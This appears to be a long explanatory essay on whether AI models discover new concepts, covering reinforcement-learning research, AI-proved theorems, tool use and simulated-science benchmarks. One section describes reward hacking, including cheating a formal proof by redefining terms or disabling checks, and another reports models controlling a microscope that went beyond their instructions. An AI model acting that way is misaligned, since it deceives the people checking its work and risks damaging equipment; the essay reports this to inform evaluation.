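Yue and colleagues conclude that practice makes a model more likely to find solutions it already had, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones. On 30 problems from a 2024 competition, one trained model could solve 19, all among the 23 that its base model could solve.

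With this many attempts, the model will get some answers right by luck. The competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. They might have been a little generous, since one of the two solutions they print as correct contains two errors that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Still, they found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

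The table also suggests that the model lost solutions because it memorised the training problems. Each step used 128 problems, so in 450 steps the model went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. After step 150, its score with one attempt rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones. Most of the loss at 256 attempts on new problems came in the same period.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a similar argument. It follows the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving other problems that the base model could solve, so the total number solved didn't show the gain. A few of the failed problems would have been solved in another 256 attempts even without training, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a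 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256. But when training concentrated on problems that the base model had failed in each of eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems on difficult tests than the base model did, with 256 attempts at each problem. Luck of this kind would not produce that increase.

### Why the results disagree

Fang Wu and colleagues gave a theoretical version of the sceptical view in *The Invisible Leash* in 2025. In the simplest case, practice changes the probability of a solution *y* to

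$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where β controls how far the model can move from its starting point and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A solution that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Strictly speaking, a language model gives every solution some probability, but one in a billion is as good as zero, because the solution will practically never turn up to earn a reward.

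However, the equation treats each problem separately. Practice on one problem changes parameters that the model also uses for other problems, so success on easy problems can make the solution to a hard one more likely before the model has found it.

Two other teams reported progress of this kind in 2025. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, then had it practise applying two in a row. The model became much better at applying three or more in a row, which it had never practised.

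*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. The chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so all 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it completes the whole solution about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now fairly easily reach a conclusion that it almost never reached before.

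The rest of the disagreement comes largely from what the researchers measured. Yue and colleagues used ordinary problems that base models sometimes solve, and mostly short training runs. Liu's and Yuan's teams included tasks that their starting models nearly always failed, which leaves more room for gains. A total such as pass@256 also shows only the gains minus the losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends counting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost. The paper distinguishes between keeping rare solutions, making reliable ones more frequent and discovering new ones, and notes that a single reward for right answers does not separate the three.

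Research on the models' internals is also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal signals whose measured link to reasoning grew from about zero to clearly positive during practice, and takes them as evidence that practice builds something new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that practice changes what a model outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both papers could be right, since they examined different things. The 13 signals may also have existed before practice with some other use.

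The 2026 results make it hard to argue that practice never extends what a model can do. They give less support to the idea that practice produces new concepts, because most of the gains could come from better use of steps the model already knew.

### New theorems

Mathematics is a good field for testing whether AI can find anything new, because a computer can check a proof of something nobody knew. Someone first writes the conjecture in the language of Lean, a proof-checking program. The model then writes a proof in the same language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, this means nobody has to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

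Companies that announce AI proofs usually leave out the failures, the costs and the human help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) reported a fairer test. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, chose 68 open conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a good journal. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, no internet access, and a library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022.

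A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures, and the other four models settled none. GPT-6 Astra settled three more in further attempts with larger budgets. The researchers spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, including 172 completed attempts on 56 conjectures that it never settled.

One of the three extra results answers a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for any *n* whole numbers with this property, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Powers of two give a fraction of a half, and the best known construction gave about 22%. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes for large enough *n*.

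Using open problems prevents a model from recalling a solution, unless a published one has been overlooked. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found published solutions that Bloom's website did not list.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by someone. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised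 14 others.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's best-known claim is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the flow as a shrinking vortex whose speed becomes infinite while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

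International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began this work after hearing a rumour that two mathematicians had solved a related problem. The mathematicians had worked on a different set of equations, but even an inaccurate rumour could have helped OpenAI decide which problem to assign to 10,000 agents.

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one, and mathematicians will have to check the one in the paper.

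On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The company has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but has not published it, so outsiders have even less evidence for judging this claim.

### When a theorem contains a new concept

A new theorem can come entirely from old concepts. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's proof of a 1962 conjecture about networks is a short argument that uses a standard technique, counting the same arrangements in two ways.

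The answer to Erdős's 1931 question is harder to classify. The model's proof uses a sequence of matrices (tables of numbers) with special properties. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found this more natural. If the lattice version helps with other problems, Bloom will deserve some of the credit for the concept.

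A concept should be useful beyond the problem it came from. Quanta Magazine describes a promising case from earlier in 2026, in which an AI solution used an existing branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques led to solutions of other important problems.

Researchers could adapt Schut and colleagues' design to test whether a definition in a model's proof is a new concept. They would give the definition, without the rest of the proof, to an older model that had not found it, and give another copy of the older model an equally long passage from a textbook. If the first copy then solved more problems on other subjects, the definition would qualify as a concept. Mathematicians would still need to check that nobody had already defined it under another name.

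### When the checker is wrong or missing

A faulty checker encourages reward hacking. If a model finds a valid solution in 1% of its attempts and exploits a flaw in the checker in 5%, training reinforces the exploit five times as often, because both earn the same reward. A checker that compares only final answers will also reward a solution whose errors happen to cancel out.

A model could cheat even on a formal proof, by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true or by switching off part of the check. Adamczewski and Bloom used a program that rejects both tricks by comparing every definition with a trusted copy and running the whole proof through the kernel again. Checkers can also fail to recognise correct solutions, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from another test because their checkers were not reliable enough at this.

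If a model never solves a hard problem by chance, its trainers can give it easier ones first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training this way can enable a model to do things its base model can't. But finding easier problems that lead towards the hard one is difficult if nobody knows what its solution looks like.

For many concepts, nobody can write a checker. Programs can check Go games and proofs because the rules of Go determine who has won and the rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid. But in 1799, nobody could have written a program to check claims about what lies beyond the red end of the spectrum, because nobody knew what was there. A checker based on the beliefs of the time would have rewarded a model for answering that there was nothing.

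## Adding tools that calculate and look things up

A program can help a model produce an answer as well as grade it. Many chatbots can now run code, search the web or query a database before they answer. These tools are useful when known facts or rules determine an answer but the model can't reliably produce it alone.

### One call to a code interpreter

Suppose a user asks for the product of two 50-digit numbers. Long multiplication takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 products of single digits, and about as many additions. If a model gets each of these 5,000 steps right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of reaching the right answer is

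$$0.999^{5000}\approx 0.0067,$$

or about 0.7%. To succeed nine times out of ten, it could make only one mistake in about 47,000 steps.

With a code interpreter, the model has to write only one line of Python:

1. The developers put a description of the interpreter in the context, including the format for requesting it.
2. The model writes a marker that opens a request, then `print(a * b)` with the user's numbers in place of *a* and *b*, then a closing marker. It produces this text like any other, one token at a time.
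3. The surrounding software detects the closing marker, pauses the model and runs the program.
4. The software adds the program's output, a number of 99 or 100 digits, to the context.
5. The model continues from there and copies the number into its answer.

The parameters stay the same. The model can still fail, because it has to copy 100 digits into the program and about 100 out of it. At 99.9% accuracy per digit, it would copy them all correctly 82% of the time.

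### A proof that tools extend a model's reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that a tool lets a model do things it could not do otherwise. They were responding to the theoretical limit on text-only reinforcement learning, under which practice can only make a model's existing solutions more or less likely. A model's "support" is the set of texts it could write with a probability above zero. Language models give every text some tiny probability, so Lin and Xu also use a stricter version, which counts only texts with at least a chosen probability ε:

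$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(p)=\{y : p(y\mid x)\ge\varepsilon\}.$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is everything that follows it in the context, including what tools return.

Their theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, the support with a tool includes all of the support without it, and more. The first half of the proof is that a model can ignore its tool and write whatever it would have written anyway. For the second half, Lin and Xu imagine a tool that gives each input a random string of *m* bits, and always the same string for the same input. A model with the tool just asks for the string, but a model without it has to guess. For a solution *y*\* that contains the string,

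$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*\mid x)=2^{-m}\,p_{\text{tool}}(y^*\mid x).$$

With 256 bits, the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

The proof relies on the strings being random. Nobody can calculate them, so the tool has information that the model lacks. A Python interpreter has no such information. Lin and Xu present the random tool as an idealised version of SHA-256, a standard method of scrambling data, but anyone with enough time can work out SHA-256 on paper from its published rules. The theorem therefore fits a database better than a calculator.

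The first half of the proof also has a gap. A model can write solutions without using its tool, but if it usually calls the tool, it will write these text-only solutions less often, and the probability of some of them may fall below ε.

### The argument from token budgets

Lin and Xu's second argument applies better to calculators. They group all the texts that carry out the same method, and call a method feasible if the model could write at least one of those texts within its token budget. Checking ten million numbers in words takes at least ten million entries, while a program with a loop takes a few dozen tokens. For any budget, some problems are so large that a method fits only if it is written as a program.

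The program stays short only if the data do not have to pass through the model's context. Lin and Xu give the example of a short command that solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, but the model would have to write the equations' million coefficients into the program unless they were already in a file. In the multiplication example, suppose that each digit and each step takes one token and that responses are limited to 16,384 tokens, as in Lin and Xu's experiments. Long multiplication then runs out of room at 89 digits, and the interpreter still runs out at about 2,000. The argument also ignores the tool's running time, although a very short program can run for longer than anyone could wait.

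A model without tools may still be able to solve a problem when one method would take too many written steps, because another method may be shorter. It cannot add the numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time, but it can use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 almost at once.

One of Lin and Xu's examples has a shortcut like this. A polygon has *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of a different length *b*, and its corners lie on a circle of radius *a* + *b*. The question is how many pairs (*m*, *n*), with neither number above 100, make this possible. The model wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940. The same answer can be found without a program, because a side as long as the radius spans 60° of the circle. If *a* shrinks to almost nothing, *b* is almost the radius, and the sides together span about *n* × 60°. If *b* shrinks instead, they span about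 *m* × 60°. When one number is below six and the other is above it, the total must pass through 360° between these extremes, and a little more algebra shows that no other pairs work. That gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs.

### What an interpreter added in practice

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter available. They compared it with the original Qwen3-8B, which had no interpreter, on two American competitions of 30 problems each and on 512 very hard problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

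| Test | 1 attempt, text only | 1 attempt, interpreter | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 competition | 63% | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| 2025 competition | 52% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| Omni-MATH problems | 36% | 51% | 68% | 82% |

The model with the interpreter outperformed the original model even with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that, with that many attempts, a model usually did worse after text-only practice than before it. Of the 512 Omni-MATH problems, the model with the interpreter solved 79 that the original had not, and failed to solve 9 that the original had.

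However, this comparison changed two things at once, because only the model with the interpreter had been trained on practice problems. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model on the same problems, but left it out of these results. Given Yue and colleagues' results, the interpreter probably accounts for most of the difference. Testing models with and without the training, each with and without the interpreter, would show how much.

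The gains extended beyond heavy calculation. With 256 attempts, the model with the interpreter still scored about 9% higher on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least suited to a standard algorithm. Lin and Xu found that the model often used short programs to test a guess on particular cases before looking for a proof. This is a sensible way to do mathematics, but it may also lead to correct answers without correct proofs.

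### Facts in the parameters and facts in a database

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compared memorising facts with looking them up. Each fact had a name, an attribute and a value, such as Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany. A network with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings. To be able to learn any set of facts, it needs at least one setting for each possible set, which requires

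$$P\ge\frac{|\mathcal N|}{b}\sum_{a}\log_2|\mathcal V_a|,$$

where |𝒩| is the number of names and |𝒱ₐ| is the number of values that attribute *a* can take.

Houliston and colleagues gave each person in their experiments one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, or about 31 bits of information per person. Earlier research suggests that language models store roughly 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, such records for a billion people would fill about 16 billion parameters. Real facts take up less room because many are related. When they made members of a family share a birthplace, address and occupation, smaller networks could memorise the data.

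A model with a database only has to copy the name and attribute into a query and the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues designed a transformer with at most eight layers that can do this for any number of names. Their proof assumes a correct database and questions in a fixed format, and does not show that training would find such a network.

They therefore trained small networks, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, to recall at least 95% of the facts. Without a database, the smallest successful network needed about eight more parameters for every extra fact. With a database, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. Networks trained on fewer facts had mostly memorised the answers, even though they could look them up. On a new database, they did worse than a network that always gives the same answer. Networks trained on more facts had learned to write queries and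 could use databases they had never seen. Raventós and colleagues found something similar with functions, where networks learned a general procedure only after the training set grew past a threshold.

In a larger test, Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as 50,000 invented facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on a test of choosing the most plausible next sentence, especially for the smaller models. Learning to use the database barely changed those scores. It took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts to make lookup worthwhile.

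The disadvantage of lookup is that a model retrieves only what it searches for, whereas a fact in its parameters can influence an answer without a search. A good database would have given Swanson every paper on fish oil, but he still had to think of comparing them with papers on Raynaud's syndrome. But a model can't always use facts it has memorised. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on repeated statements of a fact were worse at applying it, or combining it with other facts, than models trained on varied examples.

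### A tool that only supplies memory

Interpreters and databases return answers that the model did not work out, but *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that returns only symbols already in the context. The Apple study used state space models, an alternative to transformers that compresses the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. This reduces the computation needed to process long texts but limits what the model can produce.

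A model with *B* bits of memory can begin its answer in at most 2^*B* states, and that starting state determines what it can write. The sum of two *n*-digit numbers has almost 2 × 10ⁿ possible values, so a 1,000-bit memory has too few states to represent every possible sum of two numbers longer than about 300 digits. Writing out the steps first does not help, because the model cannot reread them. Malach and colleagues prove that a single tool call does not remove the limit either, because its result has to pass through the same memory.

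Repeated tool calls do remove this limit. Malach and colleagues gave their networks pointers that could move one symbol to the left or right, and a command to read the symbol there. The networks had to do the adding and carrying themselves. After training on worked examples of long addition with numbers of up to five digits, a state space model called Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers trained the same way failed on longer numbers. Short examples can be enough because each step of addition depends on only two digits and a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations.

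Mamba also learned to multiply 1,000-digit numbers by one- or two-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to ten digits. It did less well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The best of ten models trained on puzzles with up to eight discs solved 49% of 12-disc puzzles.

In a more practical test, Malach and colleagues trained Mamba and a transformer of the same size to repair programs of up to 16 files. Mamba did better than the transformer on larger programs if it had learned to run the code, fix a few files and run it again, but it failed on them if it had learned to read all the files at once and then write every change.

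They also prove that, for any task a computer can carry out, some set of training examples would let a simple learner do it at practically any length. The proof uses the tool as the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so the learner only needs to learn the machine's finite table of rules. But whoever writes the examples must already know the method. The addition experiment is good evidence that a network can apply a rule far beyond the lengths in its training data, which the networks tested on SCAN could not do. Because every training example demonstrated the rule, the experiment doesn't show that the network could discover it.

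The tool also needs plenty of memory. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a tool with a fixed number of memory states adds no more than a few extra bits of internal memory would. A tool with 1,024 states, for example, is equivalent to about ten bits. If the tool is an unlimited tape, a small network can in principle carry out any computation.

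### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

A few months before Malach and colleagues' paper, another team at Apple had used the Tower of Hanoi to argue that AI models have trouble reasoning. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves one disc at a time, never puts a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to transfer the whole stack to another peg. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

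$$T(n)=2T(n-1)+1=2^n-1,$$

which is 255 for eight discs and 32,767 for fifteen.

The team's paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested models that reason at length before they answer. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the tests used four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, according to InfoQ's *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain difficulty. The models also began to write less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had tokens left. Dubach notes in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* that giving them the algorithm did not move the point of collapse. According to The Decoder, the team concluded that language models match patterns and lack reasoning that generalises.

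Occasional errors alone would make the success rate fall steeply as discs are added. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of puzzles with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Leading models' success rate fell even faster, from a little under 80% with seven discs to almost zero with eight. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so independent errors at a constant rate would have left a success rate of roughly 0.8², or 64%.

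Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) reports that the paper drew several rebuttals. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the models run out of output tokens on harder puzzles. This is a good objection for fifteen discs, where the list of moves would take over 160,000 tokens at five tokens a move. It does not explain the failures with eight discs, where the list would take only about 1,300 tokens.

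Alex Lawsen, who wrote one of the replies, asked the models to write a program that prints the moves instead of listing the moves themselves. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Thinking AI isn't so smart after all, Apple study finds*, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 then easily solved puzzles with 15 discs.

The results are compatible because the models could state the rule precisely enough for a computer to follow, but could not reliably carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves. Their failure is therefore poor evidence that they lacked the concept, since a person who understands the puzzle would probably make a mistake in 32,767 moves. It does show that these 2025 models could not be trusted with a long calculation on their own, even when given the method.

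Lawsen's result is also weak evidence of understanding, because the program is a standard exercise for beginners and almost certainly appears many times in the training data. A better test would ask a question whose short answer depends on how the solution works, such as which disc moves on the 20,000th move of the fifteen-disc puzzle. The smallest disc makes every odd-numbered move, the second smallest makes moves 2, 6, 10 and so on, and each larger disc moves half as often as the one before. Since 20,000 is 2⁵ times an odd number, 625, the answer is the sixth smallest disc. A model may have read about this pattern too, so a tester could also change the rules, for example by forbidding moves between two of the pegs, and ask for a new program.

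### A correct program for the wrong question

An interpreter runs any valid program, whether or not it answers the user's question. One of Lin and Xu's examples illustrates the danger. The problem is to find the largest λ such that, for any positive numbers *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, at least one of the equations

$$pz^3+2qz^2+2rz+s=0,\qquad qz^3+2pz^2+2sz+r=0$$

has a solution *z* = *a* + *bi* with |*b*| ≥ λ|*a*|. The model chose some values and wrote short programs to solve for *z*. The programs worked, but they solved only the first equation, even when the second was different.

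This did no harm in the cases the model tried, but it would have mattered with *p* = 1, *q* = 1.5, *r* = 2 and *s* = 2. The first equation then has the solutions −1 and −1 ± *i*, so the largest ratio of |*b*| to |*a*| is 1. The second has a solution with a ratio of about 3.9. A program that solved only the first equation would suggest that λ cannot be more than 1.

The model then argued that any solution of the first equation with *b* ≠ 0 must have a ratio greater than √3, but the same four numbers are a counterexample. Its final answer, √3, is still correct. A checker that compared only final answers would have given it full marks, and Lin and Xu describe the response as moving towards "a rigorous algebraic proof".

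The interpreter could not have corrected this mistake, because nothing in the program indicated that there were two equations. A model needs enough of the relevant concept to form the right query and interpret the result. Similarly, someone who has never heard of blood ammonia would not think to look it up in a patient's record, and would not know what the number meant.

A calculator works on the numbers it receives, and a database returns what someone has already recorded. That record may well be new to the model, but neither tool makes observations. If nobody has taken a measurement, the model needs a tool that can take it.

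### The model's ability or the system's

Whether a model can multiply two 50-digit numbers is debatable if it uses an interpreter to do so. Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They say that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. They added conditions, including that Otto always has the notebook available and automatically trusts what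 is written in it.

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised what became the main objection, that something can be closely connected to a person's thinking without being part of it. For example, borrowing a pocket calculator does not make it part of the borrower's mind. Clark and Chalmers's conditions exclude the borrowed calculator, because the borrower does not always have it, but they do not answer the general objection. Even if Otto always had his notebook with him, Adams and Aizawa would still consider it a tool he uses rather than part of his mind.

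Clark and Chalmers's view implies that an interpreter permanently connected to a chatbot can reasonably be considered part of the system that multiplies, and that the model would lose the ability if a tester disconnected the interpreter. Adams and Aizawa's view implies that the model never had the ability. Nothing that happens during the multiplication would show which view is right.

Replacing either the model or the tool is a more useful way to judge what the model has learned. When Houliston and colleagues gave a network a new database, it could still write queries but gave different facts, so the network had learned to query and the facts were in the database. A much weaker model would do about as well at the 50-digit multiplication if it could copy the digits, so the interpreter is doing the arithmetic. Mamba, by contrast, had learned to add, because the tool only read out symbols and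 the network did all the adding, although it could not add long numbers without the tool.

Malach and colleagues point out that people now rarely use standalone language models, and that a network that is weaker alone can be stronger as part of a system. A claim that an AI can do something should therefore name the tools as well as the model, since the same model may fail without them.

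## Adding instruments that measure the world

If nobody has recorded a fact, and it doesn't follow from recorded facts, a model can learn it only from a new observation. Herschel needed thermometers to detect infrared light, but many phone cameras can now detect it. If you point a television remote at one of these cameras and press a button, the phone shows a purplish-white spot that you can't see when you look at the remote directly. A chatbot that accepts pictures can examine a photo of the spot, but it depends on the same three steps as Herschel did.

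First, a sensor has to respond. A camera's silicon chip responds to light somewhat beyond red, including the infrared wavelength that remotes use. Second, the camera has to turn the response into something the model can read. An ordinary digital picture stores only an amount of red, green and blue for each point, but the coloured filters over the chip all let some infrared through, so the picture records it as a mixture of those colours. Third, the model has to work out the cause, and the picture alone could equally well show a small purple lamp. The model could ask the user to photograph the remote through fully exposed and developed colour film, which looks black and would block a purple lamp's light but lets infrared through.

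A model that explains the spot correctly has probably read about this trick, so the example is a poor test of discovery. It is also an easy case, because the phone's makers have already done the first two steps.

In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) gave models control of an atomic force microscope, which moves a very fine tip across a surface to map bumps far too small to see with light. The models were given 100 tasks in running the microscope and analysing its images, and struggled even with some basic ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than expected from its good scores on written questions about materials. Some models also went beyond their instructions, which is a worry because a careless move can damage the tip or the sample. These models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how well current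 ones would do. Most researchers avoid the expense of real equipment by simulating both the instrument and the world it measures.

### Choosing where to measure

A model with a working instrument still has to decide where to use it. Suppose that the force between two objects falls either as 1/*r*² or as 1/*r*^2.1, and that each reading has a random error of 5%. Readings at a single distance can't separate the two laws, because each has an unknown constant that can be adjusted to fit. If the model takes a pair of readings at distances that differ by a factor *R*, the laws predict that the force will fall by a factor of *R*² or *R*^2.1. The logarithms of these predictions differ by 0.1 ln *R*, and the error in the logarithm of the measured ratio is about 0.05√2. With *n* pairs, the laws are therefore

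$$z=\frac{0.1\ln R}{0.05\sqrt2}\,\sqrt n$$

standard errors apart. Doubling the distance gives only 0.98 standard errors per pair, so it takes five pairs to get past two (four give 1.96). Increasing the distance tenfold gives 3.26 from a single pair, which is worth about eleven pairs at double the distance.

The best second distance for a measurement depends on the instrument. If the sensor's error is a fixed amount, such as 5% of the nearer force, a reading at ten times the distance is useless because the force there is about 100 times weaker. The best second distance is then only about 1.7 times the first.

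A constant sensor error is worse, because repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. Suppose a force follows 1/*r*^2.1 and is measured at two distances, one ten times the other. The true force at the farther distance is 0.79% of the force at the nearer one. If the sensor always reads too high by 0.2% of the nearer force, it shows 0.99%. The inverse-square law predicts 1%, so the wrong law fits almost perfectly. A reading with the source removed would reveal the error, much as Herschel's thermometers in the shade revealed changes in room temperature.

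### Finding altered laws

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, tested whether models can choose measurements well enough to find a physical law. In one of their simulated worlds, a model sets two masses and the distance between them, and the simulator returns the force. The researchers altered 12 real laws, for example by changing an exponent or replacing an addition with a multiplication, to produce 108 new ones that a model could not simply recall. In the simplest version of each task, the model measures the law's output directly. In the two harder versions, the law is part of a larger system, and the model must work back to it using the system's other equations, which the prompt supplies. An answer is correct if the formula has the right form, even if the values of physical constants are wrong.

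Each model attempted all 324 tasks four times, both with and without a code interpreter.

| Model | Correct without an interpreter | Correct with an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% |

The interpreter helped the weaker models, which needed it for arithmetic, but the stronger ones did slightly worse with it. GPT-5's drop could be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's is much too large for that. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models used the interpreter to fit a formula early and stopped considering others once they had one that was good enough. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning, phrases such as "what if" became much rarer relative to phrases such as "verify" when it could run code even once. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this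 is only a correlation.

The readings in these tasks normally contain no error. Adding noise at a level of only 0.0001 lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16%. If that level means an error of 0.01% per reading, two readings, one taken at twice the distance of the other, would still separate 1/*r*² from 1/*r*^2.1 by about 490 standard errors, so the noisy readings still contained plenty of information about the exponent. The model was probably looking for a formula that matched its readings exactly, but readings from real instruments almost never fit a formula exactly.

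In *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026), a language model proposed several laws, and a program then chose the measurements on which those laws disagreed most. With this procedure, on medium-difficulty tasks with an interpreter, GPT-4.1-mini needed 8.6 measurements per task instead of 22.5 and found the right form in 40% of attempts instead of 17%. Choosing the measurements at random worked nearly as well, which may be because the readings were exact, so almost any new measurement would rule out a wrong law. The reduction in measurements may have come from other parts of the procedure that the ordinary models did not get, such as the small batches of measurements and the automatic analysis of the results.

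### Keeping track of the evidence

In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues studied how models respond to evidence against their own ideas. They had models keep a record of each hypothesis, how much they believed it, and which experiments supported or contradicted it. The models also compared four candidates whenever they proposed a new hypothesis, and reviewed the whole record before submitting an answer. On NewtonBench, this raised the score of Gemini 3.7 Flash from 37.7% to 53.0%, and that of Muse Glimmer, a small open model from Meta, from 66.5% to 72.1%. GPT-5's 2025 score is higher, but Yu and colleagues tested smaller, cheaper models.

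They also sorted the mistakes of a third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With the record, the share of attempts in which it made claims that its own data did not support fell from 25% to 20%, and the share in which it noticed evidence against a hypothesis but kept believing it fell from 16% to 10%. The share in which it considered too few possibilities fell less, from 17% to 15%.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier tests for mostly changing the numbers in familiar laws and telling the model which variables matter. Its simulated worlds include hidden types of particle, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), a success requires both accurate predictions and a good explanation. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 2 of 33 single attempts (6%), and in 5 of 33 (15%) when it kept the record. With so few successes, the size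 of the improvement is very uncertain.

### A limited number of observations

In earlier experiments, trainers supplied every position to the networks that predicted orbits. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) required models to choose when to observe. A model could request the positions of two simulated stars at up to 100 moments, with no more than ten per request, and use Python to analyse them. The questions included finding a star's mass, its greatest speed and the law of gravity governing its motion.

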